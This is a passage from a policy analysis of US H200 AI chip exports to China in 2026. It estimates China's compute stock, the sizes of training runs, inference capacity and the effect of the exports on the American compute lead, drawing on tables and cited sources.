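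Early news reports disagreed about when the rule would apply. ABC News reported on 16 November that it "took effect immediately," while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take effect in 90 days. Morrison Foerster's account of the published text explains the confusion, because different parts have different dates:

| Date | What applies |
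|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including the license requirements for new exports and transfers |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | The public comment period ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must have a license |

The February deadline will matter most for the baseline, because it concerns the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were already renting. A data center that misses it may "face future export restrictions," a serious threat to a provider that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but the chips already installed would still work. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of existing arrangements contestable. Chinese companies may therefore still have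 had most of their rented capacity in early December 2026, but with much less certainty about keeping or expanding it.

### Huawei's Horinger site and China's electricity

Satellite images show how much computing power China can put in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the rooftop cooling equipment and looked for moving fans and water vapor to see which buildings were running. They then inferred which chips the buildings contained from Huawei's estimated sales.

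They conclude that Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so by this measure Horinger is two years behind.

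A fourth building should bring Huawei's Horinger data center to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The record for the largest data center has been doubling about every seven months, so Horinger will fall further behind the largest sites.

The 7 percent figure compares two individual sites rather than the total computing power of each country. Horinger has less than 3 percent of the computing power in China, and Chinese companies spread their chips over many smaller data centers.

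Electricity supply does not explain why these sites are small. Horinger's operating buildings use about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.28 kilowatts for an H200 in its server. If every AI chip in China were as inefficient as Horinger's, 3.1 million H100-equivalents would use about 57 terawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. That is less than 1 percent of the more than 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates annually. Individual sites may still have to wait for grid connections, and inefficient chips cost more to run. But even McGuire, who favors strict export controls, considers electricity one of the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

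### The baseline at the end of 2026

Adding up the sources gives the following totals, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Source | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports before the H200 | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1.6 |
| Chinese chips made through 2025 | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.1 |
| Chinese chips made in 2026 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| **Total in China** | **3.1** | **2.5 to 4.2** |
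| Rented abroad before the November rule | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| **Total including rentals** | **4.1** | **3.4 to 5.5** |

The low end for 2026 production is McGuire's median forecast for Huawei, with nothing added for other companies. The high end is the upper limit of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, about 1.4 million, plus 0.2 million for the other companies. The ranges for the totals are narrower than the sums of the individual ranges because the estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high.

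ChinaTalk's own total for about the end of 2025 was 2.8 million, including rentals, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article reached almost the same number by estimating how much computing power China needed to train and run its models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate assumes that about 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent possible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

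An official Chinese figure is somewhat closer to the table's estimate. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit speed, it equals 1.6 million H100s, compared with the table's 2.0 million for chips in China through 2025. The official count may well leave out many smuggled chips.

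Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 percent to more than 12 percent, largely because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates from customs and production data that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of more than 12 percent also includes rented chips.

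Chinese developers cannot use all of this at once. Cottier and Bye assume that a chip takes four months to go from sale to operation, so about a third of the chips made in 2026, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, would not yet be running at the end of the year. Some of the oldest A100s have probably also failed. The computing power running in China is therefore probably closer to 2.7 million H100-equivalents than to 3.1 million.

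## What the added chips could train and serve

A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the main training run of Kimi K3, one of China's best models, in about ten weeks. Several companies reportedly received that many chips in 2026. Matching the largest American training runs of late 2026 would probably take several hundred thousand H200s working together, more than any single buyer could get under the American licenses.

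### Calculating the size of a training run

The computation a group of chips can do is:

FLOP = chips × dense speed per chip × utilization × seconds

For 10,000 H200s training in 16 bits for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, this gives:

10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

With 100,000 chips the result is 3.1 × 10^26, and with 600,000 it is about 1.8 × 10^27, if the developer can connect the chips without losing efficiency.

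Utilization of 40 percent is somewhat optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s. The H200 has faster links and better memory than the H800, so its utilization should be near the top of that range or above it. If failures also stop progress a fifth of the time, overall utilization falls from 40 to 32 percent.

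Training in 8 bits doubles the H200's peak speed, but utilization usually falls because the memory and links do not get any faster. These are the results for 10,000 H200s over 90 days:

| Utilization | 16-bit training (FLOP) | 8-bit training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 30 percent | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 15 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, so a developer's engineering can matter as much as having five times as many chips.

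### How large the leading models' training runs were

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, so most figures are outside estimates. The table shows how long H200s would take to do the same amount of computation at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

| Model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Days on 10,000 H200s | Days on 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 29 | 3 |
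| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 70 | 7 |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 73 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 146 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 439 | 44 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 1,462 | 146 |

The first two estimates come from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. They assume Kimi K3 used 35 trillion tokens of data, the amount Meituan reported for LongCat, because Moonshot has not disclosed the actual amount. The other estimates are from Epoch AI, which considers the two Claude figures speculative.

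Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Chinese developers have favored such designs, which make a small number of H200s more useful to them.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that these were Huawei's older 910B or something similar, and estimate that the run took about 33 days. By the formula, 10,000 H200s could finish the same run in 29 days. A delivery of that size would therefore spare a developer from assembling and programming a much larger cluster of weaker chips, but China can already complete runs of this size without H200s.

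The largest American training runs are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run a year later. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

The size of the largest data centers suggests a similar figure. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, could do 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days under the same assumptions. Companies need some of their chips for other work, so actual training runs may have been smaller. A reasonable range for the late-2026 frontier is 1 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

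Here is how the delivery scenarios compare if every H200 worked on a single 90-day run in 16 bits:

| H200s in mainland China | FLOP in 90 days | Comparable training run |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 50,000 (reported deliveries) | 0.6 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025 |
| 90,000 (highest likely deliveries) | 2.8 × 10^26 | Between Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 6.2 × 10^26 | Slightly larger than Grok 4, from July 2025 |
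| 600,000 (Hong Kong stock) | 1.8 × 10^27 | Low end of the late-2026 frontier |
| 900,000 (American ceiling) | 2.8 × 10^27 | Middle of the late-2026 frontier |

Only the last two scenarios clearly allow a training run at the late-2026 frontier. With 200,000 chips, a developer could barely reach it by training in 8 bits at 40 percent utilization. The chips that probably arrived would support a training run about as large as those for the leading American models of spring 2025.

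### Why the chips would not form one cluster

Washington licensed about ten companies to buy the H200, and most of them compete with one another. If ten buyers shared 200,000 chips equally, each could do 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about two and a half times the compute of Kimi K3's training run. Even if Beijing let in all the chips, the reported American cap of 75,000 or 100,000 per company would limit each buyer to at most about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 292 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 195 days with 8-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilization.

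A buyer could add H200s to its existing Nvidia chips much more easily than to a cluster of Ascends. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find little public evidence of anyone training a single model across chips from different makers.

China would also need a data center large enough to hold a giant cluster. The servers for 600,000 H200s would draw about 768 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the third-largest AI data center in the world, had about 824 megawatts of power capacity in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). No data center had the computing power of 600,000 H200s until March 2026. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, the largest Chinese one in Epoch AI's data, has the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s.

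Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but Chinese AI development has so far been scattered. According to a transcript translated by Momentum Works (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained to investors in 2026 that resources are spread thin because China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. However, people cited by Fortune (2026) said that DeepSeek paused a later funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his remarks, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

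### One developer's year with 100,000 H200s

A company with 100,000 H200s would use only some of their computing power over a year to train any one model. It would also need chips to test ideas, produce training data, train models it never releases and run models for customers (inference). OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

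Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, take up only a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu estimated that these runs accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

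Suppose the developer uses half of its chips for serving and spends a fifth of the rest on final runs, divided 70 to 30 between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The last division is only illustrative. Over a year, the chips would do the following:

| Use | H200s, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | 3.7 trillion tokens a day |
| Experiments, training data and unreleased models | 40,000 | Knowledge and data for later models |
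| Pretraining released models | 7,000 | 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning for released models | 3,000 | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The table assumes only 10 percent utilization for reinforcement learning, since most of that time goes into generating attempts.

The released models get about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If all 100,000 chips spent the whole year on pretraining, they would do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times as much. The developer could devote the whole cluster to pretraining for 26 days instead of spreading it over the year, then return the chips to other work.

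The developer could also train much larger models by changing how it divides the chips:

- If it served customers entirely on Ascends, it could use all its H200s for research and training. The computation for pretraining would double to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.
- If it also spent half of its research computing on final runs instead of a fifth, pretraining would get 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4.

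Moving customers to Ascends is realistic. Epoch AI (2026) judges that Chinese developers already use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pretrain large models. Beijing also reportedly wants companies to reserve H200s for training. Cutting back on experiments is riskier. A company that follows others can skip some experiments because it already knows which methods work. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and much of MiniMax's share comes from an uncertain estimate for its video model.

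Researchers are also becoming heavy users of inference. The value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek's next model should first help its own staff build the one after it. A developer short of chips may therefore have to choose between giving its researchers more AI help and more chips for experiments.

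By American standards, 100,000 H200s is no longer a large fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about that much computing power at the end of 2023 and about 17 times as much two years later.

### How many tokens the chips could serve

In SemiAnalysis's test of GLM-5, each H200 processed 852 tokens per second while each user received about 25 tokens per second. At that rate, one chip could process 74 million tokens a day, 10,000 chips could process 0.74 trillion, and 100,000 could process 7.4 trillion. Each request in the test used about 9,000 tokens, so 10,000 chips could handle about 82 million requests a day and 100,000 about 818 million. If each user needed 60 tokens per second, these totals would fall by about 40 percent. Demand varies during the day, so a real service would process less than these maximums.

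Published figures for Chinese usage are far larger:

| | Trillion tokens per day |
|---|---|
| **10,000 H200s running GLM-5** | **0.74** |
| Beijing's first "token factory" | up to 1.4 |
| DeepSeek's business customers (estimate) | 3 to 10 |
| **100,000 H200s running GLM-5** | **7.4** |
| ByteDance's Doubao, March 2026 | more than 120 |
| All of China, March 2026 | 140 |
| All of China, June 2026 | more than 500 |

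The March figures come from CGTN (2026). People's Daily Online's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) is the source for the June figure and the capacity of the token factory, a data center that sells tokens instead of renting out chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate DeepSeek's demand from its revenue and prices, and leave out its free chatbot.

By this comparison, 100,000 H200s could serve most or all of DeepSeek's business customers but only about 1.5 percent of China's total usage. The 1.5 percent figure is probably too low. At the benchmark speed, serving China's total of 500 trillion tokens a day would take 6.8 million H200s, more than twice all the computing power in China. Many of the tokens in the official count must therefore take much less computation than those in the test, either because they come from smaller models or because the provider can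 reuse earlier processing of the same prompt.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates for DeepSeek support the same conclusion. By their calculations, 16,000 Ascends running DeepSeek's largest model could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day in practice. That is about three to four times as many tokens per chip as the H200 processed in the GLM-5 test, even though the Ascends are weaker chips. If H200s matched that rate per chip on DeepSeek's traffic, 100,000 of them could process 19 to 30 trillion tokens a day, or 4 to 6 percent of China's usage in June.

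Demand could absorb that capacity quickly. According to People's Daily Online, JPMorgan predicts that Chinese token use will grow about 370-fold between 2025 and 2030, or roughly 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, usage would grow by 6 percent in less than three weeks. Extra H200s would help a company that is turning customers away, but even 100,000 would not end a national shortage for long.

### How much better the models would be

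More computing power generally makes better models possible, but Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power suggests. Since 2023, they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Kimi K3 used about a twentieth of the computation estimated for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. If computation grows fivefold a year, a twentyfold difference amounts to about 22 months of growth.

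Liang is more pessimistic about the gap. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to minutes of the investor meeting, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and uses about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang reportedly attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. He was speaking to investors whose money could buy more chips, so he had a reason to emphasize the shortage.

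According to the minutes, Liang also said that the largest models use about 800 billion weights per token, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced ones. Training a model that size on 35 trillion tokens takes 6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion = 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek reportedly has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. The training run would take eight months on those chips, even if they did nothing else, and seven weeks on 100,000 H200s.

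Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all of its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing power. Denain and Wu's method for converting FLOP into dollars gives a much lower cost for the final run:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 30 percent utilization and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $240 million to $470 million. Experiments and failed attempts would raise the total to several times that amount. Liang's statement makes more sense if he meant the whole development program, a much larger dataset or the cost of buying the chips.

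Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in several ways that require fewer chips. One is using more efficient methods, which Epoch AI describes as the main way for companies short of computing power to compete. Another is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu. Distillation helps a developer catch up, but it helps much less in overtaking the model being copied. A Chinese company that reached the frontier would need to run more experiments of its own, which would take more chips.

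Computing power also cannot make up for poor methods. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

Data is another constraint. In the transcript, Liang traces DeepSeek's weakness in post-training mainly to a lack of high-quality data labeled by people. He says half of the company's core researchers are working on this and that neither money nor chips limits their pace. That contradicts his broader claim that computing power explains every difference. He expected Chinese companies to handle the data problem fairly well within a year and described the shortage of AI talent as temporary. If he is right about both, chips will account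 for more of the remaining gap.

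## Whether the exports add to China's total and narrow the American lead

In 2026, the United States added about 20 times as much AI computing power as China would have added without any H200s. The H200s that probably reached mainland China lowered that ratio only slightly, to between 18 and 20. If all 900,000 chips the January rule allowed had arrived without replacing any chips Chinese companies would otherwise have obtained, the ratio would have been about 11.

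### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of selling the H200 argue that it is an older chip. American companies were already buying Blackwells when Trump announced the sales, so Chinese developers would get a chip that their American competitors were replacing. Supporters also consider Huawei's chips close enough to Nvidia's that a ban gains little. McGuire, who opposes the sales, agrees that this view was one reason for the decision. If Chinese developers will get good chips either way, supporters argue, Nvidia might as well earn the money and keep those developers using its software. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in an April 2026 podcast interview that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News.

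McGuire and the Institute for Progress (IFP) argue that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so Huawei sells everything it makes and each imported H200 adds to that supply. They also expect Beijing to protect its chipmakers whatever the United States does, so H200 sales would give China more computing power without slowing Huawei. McGuire adds that plentiful imports could let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China.

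Much of this disagreement is about the quantities in one formula:

American lead = (A − 1.7 × N) ÷ (C + a × H)

- A is the computing power the United States adds in a year, measured in H200s.
- C is what China adds without H200s.
- H is the number of H200s that reach China.
- a is the fraction of each H200 that is a real addition. At 1, every H200 comes on top of the chips China would have had anyway. At 0, each one only replaces another chip.
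- N is the number of H200s that Nvidia makes specially for China. In the worst case, each one costs American buyers 1.7 H200s' worth of newer chips.

Supporters of sales think C is large and a is small, while opponents think C is small and a is close to 1. If Nvidia sells only chips it already has, N is zero and exports reduce the lead by the same percentage however large A is.

### Whether an H200 replaces another chip

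An H200 takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand at home and paused its plans to sell AI chips abroad. Cambricon was also planning for strong demand. It hoped to sell 300,000 chips that year, according to McGuire, though a sales target is much weaker evidence of demand than a full order book.

Huawei would probably have sold out even if Chinese buyers had received 900,000 H200s, though its actual sales don't prove this, because Beijing was keeping most H200s out at the time. Nvidia had recorded Chinese demand for more than two million H200s. TechInsights put China's unconstrained demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, enough for 1.5 million to 1.9 million chips at $27,000 each. After 900,000 deliveries, buyers would still have wanted at least 600,000 more, equal to over half of Chinese chipmakers' output that year. Some of that demand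 was probably exaggerated, so Huawei might have lost some sales at that volume, but 200,000 H200s would hardly have affected its sales.

Unofficial prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, the asking price for an H200 in mainland China had tripled in a year to more than $110,000, four times Nvidia's reported price. If Ascends were a good substitute and easy to buy, few customers would consider paying so much.

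The price doesn't show how many chips Chinese companies would buy at $110,000 each, because it was an asking price that came from one person, and a few desperate buyers can set the price in a small market. It also doesn't show how much of the shortage comes from American controls, since Beijing was blocking imports too. Some of the increase may have been worldwide. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that the median rent for an H200 rose 25 percent during 2025, from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, although older chips normally get cheaper. But that increase is far smaller than a tripling.

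The same source told Reuters that Blackwell servers were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, according to AsiaOne. That was 3.3 times the price of an H200 server for about 2.25 times the 8-bit speed, so sellers were asking about 50 percent more for the same amount of arithmetic. Chinese buyers apparently valued the newer chips for more than their 8-bit speed, which fits the supporters' view of the H200 as second-best. However, smugglers also charge for the risk of being caught, which could account for some of the difference.

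H200s are more likely to replace smuggled chips than Huawei chips. A company that can buy an H200 legally for $27,000 has little reason to pay a smuggler four times as much. If smuggling had continued at its 2025 pace, it would have brought in chips equivalent to almost 500,000 H100s in 2026, so the reduction in smuggling could be large. The Institute for Progress assumed that China would still smuggle Blackwells after H200 sales became legal, because Blackwells are better. That seems right for the best-funded developers, but smugglers also sell Hopper chips, and legal H200s would undercut those sales.

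H200s could replace chips rented abroad too, though this matters less if the November 2026 rule on remote access takes those chips away anyway.

### What Beijing's restrictions did to both arguments

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress correctly predicted that Chinese companies would want large numbers of H200s and that Beijing would protect domestic chipmakers. It also noted that Beijing had not restricted chips as good as the H200, and it expected large purchases. But Beijing began blocking the H200 within days of the January rule.

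McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips from Washington. Beijing then got access to the much better H200 and refused most of those too. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a simpler explanation is that it really wants to protect Huawei. AsiaOne likewise reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

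Even when Washington allows sales, Beijing decides how many of the chips Chinese developers can use, which is a serious problem for the argument that sales keep China dependent. Sales also took little revenue from Huawei, because it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Competition from H200s could have forced Huawei to lower its prices, but it would still have sold its whole output.

The software argument held up better. The Institute for Progress acknowledged in a footnote that a complete American ban could lead Beijing to send more of Huawei's chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would then improve Huawei's software. It replied that this was already happening, and that good software is little use to Huawei without enough chips. DeepSeek's release of its Ascend code in December 2026 shows that such developers can make a difference, since other companies can now use months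 of its engineers' work. But American policy probably had little to do with this in 2026, because Washington had approved most of the H200 sales by May and Beijing was telling companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

Huawei's shortage may also ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. As Huawei gets closer to meeting demand, each imported H200 becomes more likely to replace a Huawei sale. The supporters' argument about revenue, weak in 2026, could therefore be stronger by the end of the decade.

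### Whether H200s for China cost American buyers newer chips

Exports from Nvidia's existing stock probably take very few chips away from American buyers. According to IFP, recorded worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia still had about 700,000 H200s. Most American companies wanted Blackwells instead.

These sales figures also suggest that the ceiling on exports was rising slowly. Even if all 23,000 chips were H200s for American data centers, the ceiling would have risen by fewer than 12,000 that quarter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had estimated 150,000.

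A lower price might have attracted more American buyers. Online sellers in the United States charged about $30,000 to $34,000 for an H200, compared with the $27,000 Nvidia was reportedly asking in China. But large American companies negotiate discounts, and some could reportedly buy H200s for $17,000 to $19,000. IFP therefore found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would leave too few for American buyers.

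New H200s are different, because Nvidia makes them from scarce parts:

- **Memory.** The H200 uses six stacks of the same memory as the B200, which uses eight. Nvidia can move these stacks from one chip to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Micron, one of the three main suppliers, could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand.
- **Wafers.** TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production lines. Rubin needs a newer process, but 85 to 90 percent of the equipment is the same, so continued H200 production could delay TSMC's conversion of older lines.
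- **Packaging.** TSMC's capacity for joining processors and memory was sold out. The American company Amkor reportedly packages most H200s for China, which relieves some of the pressure on TSMC.

The American loss could be larger than the Chinese gain. In the worst case, each new H200 uses memory that would have gone into three-quarters of a B200, a loss of 1.7 times the H200's 8-bit speed. If the memory would have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200 chips instead, the loss is almost 2.6 times the H200's speed.

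Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026. In the worst case, making them deprived American buyers of computing power equal to 425,000 H200s, or about 2 percent of what the United States added that year. That loss is almost five times the computing power of the 90,000 H200s that may have reached the mainland. Nvidia could have avoided most of the loss by waiting for Beijing's decision and selling its old stock first. Huang said in mid-March that production for China would restart, so the final number may have been higher.

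The January rule's supply condition doesn't reliably prevent this, because the rule gives no method for checking what the exporter certifies. Nvidia knows its own orders but cannot know what TSMC or a memory maker would have produced for someone else. The condition also protects only chips for use in the United States, not those American companies install abroad.

Another weakness is timing, because Nvidia made the 250,000 chips before it had exported any H200s under the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security could still block their export, but their memory could no longer be used in B200s. By the end of May, the bureau had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, more than the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's old stock. Unless many of those chips were not H200s, the bureau must have approved some of the new ones too.

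### Forecasts of the American lead

The best-known forecasts compare how much computing power the United States and China would gain in 2026, rather than how much each has altogether. In its December report, the Institute for Progress estimated these ratios:

| Scenario for 2026 | American companies use 8-bit arithmetic | American companies use 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 | 49 |
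| Unrestricted H200 exports, lower Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, higher Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The report's summary gives 1.2 instead of 1.3 for the lowest ratio. The export scenarios include some smuggled Blackwells and up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies. They also assume that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwells, but get only 70 percent as much training power. In some scenarios, Nvidia makes fewer Blackwells so that it can make more H200s.

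IFP had earlier forecast a ratio of 31 without exports and less than 4 with sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. That forecast used total processing performance (TPP), so it is not directly comparable with either column.

McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026. These would give China more new computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. McGuire used high estimates for Huawei's production to avoid exaggerating the effect of the imports. But three million is more than three times what the January rule allowed.

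### The lead in 2026, recalculated

Any estimate of American output has to use the same unit for every chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts H100-equivalents by dense 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia uses TPP instead, and estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Blackwells' TPP is based on their 4-bit speed. If 93 percent of the chips were B300s and 7 percent were Rubins, they would equal 23 million H100s by TPP but only about 16 million by 8-bit speed. A low share for Rubin is plausible because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

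Google is the next-largest source. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If shipments grew at the industry's usual pace in the other quarters, the year's total would be about 6 million. The Institute for Progress attributed about a quarter of American output to companies other than Nvidia and Google, a share that would add 7 million. American companies would then have produced about 29 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

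Calculating from worldwide sales gives almost the same result. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 60 percent of all sales to date. Sales would then be 12 million in 2025 and 30 million in 2026, including about 1 million from Chinese companies.

About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. At that share, the country added about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and had about 36 million by the end of the year. China added 1.1 million without H200s and had 3.1 million. The table assumes that every H200 was an addition and came from existing stock:

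| H200s reaching mainland China | American lead in 2026 additions | American lead in total stock | Total stock, including chips China rents abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| 20,000 to 50,000 (reported deliveries) | 19.6 to 19.1 | 11.5 to 11.4 | 8.7 |
| 90,000 (highest likely deliveries) | 18.5 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | 16.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 600,000 (Hong Kong stock) | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
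| 900,000 (American ceiling) | 11.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

The decimals show small differences between scenarios and are not a sign of precision. Deliveries probably reduced the American lead in new computing power by 2 to 8 percent. Deliveries up to the full American ceiling would have reduced it by 45 percent.

The American lead in total stock was only about sevenfold at the end of 2025, when the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. The lead therefore grew during 2026, and it would have grown even with 900,000 H200s, though more slowly. To stop it from growing, China would have needed about two million H200s on top of its own production. These stock estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's customs data, about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, which implies a roughly sevenfold lead. If those data cover most of 2026, the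 table's figure of 11.6 is too high.

### Which assumptions change the result most

| Change to the calculation of 2026 additions | Lead without H200s | Lead with 900,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11 |
| Chinese companies produced 0.7 million H100-equivalents | 31 | 14 |
| Chinese companies produced 1.6 million | 14 | 9 |
| The United States got nothing from companies other than Nvidia and Google | 15 | 8 |
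| Chips that support 4-bit arithmetic use it | 26 | 17 |
| Half of the H200s replaced other chips | 20 | 14 |
| Nvidia made all the H200s from parts for B200s | 20 | 10 |

Without H200s, the lead depends most on China's own production. Plausible estimates of that production give leads from 14 to 31, a much wider range than the difference the 90,000 H200s that may have arrived would make to the lead. If smugglers brought in another 500,000 H100-equivalents, the lead would be the same as in the row for 1.6 million.

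American output affects the size of the lead but not the percentage by which exports reduce it. That percentage depends on the number of H200s, the share that add to China's total instead of replacing other chips, and how much computing power China gets from other sources. The number of H200s matters most because it could have been anywhere from 20,000 to 900,000. By comparison, even assuming that half of them replaced other chips only raises the lowest ratio from 11 to 14.

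Using 4-bit arithmetic increases the American lead less than the Institute for Progress expected. The institute assumed that Huawei's chips could not use 4-bit numbers, but the Ascend 950 can. Huawei also made more chips than the institute expected.

### How each side can answer the other's numbers

Supporters of sales can reply that the institute's most alarming ratios describe a policy that Washington never adopted. The January rule allowed about 900,000 H200s. With the 2026 figures, China would need about 3 million to reduce the American lead to 4 to 1, and about 7 million to reduce it to 1.3 to 1, even if Nvidia made every one from parts for American chips.

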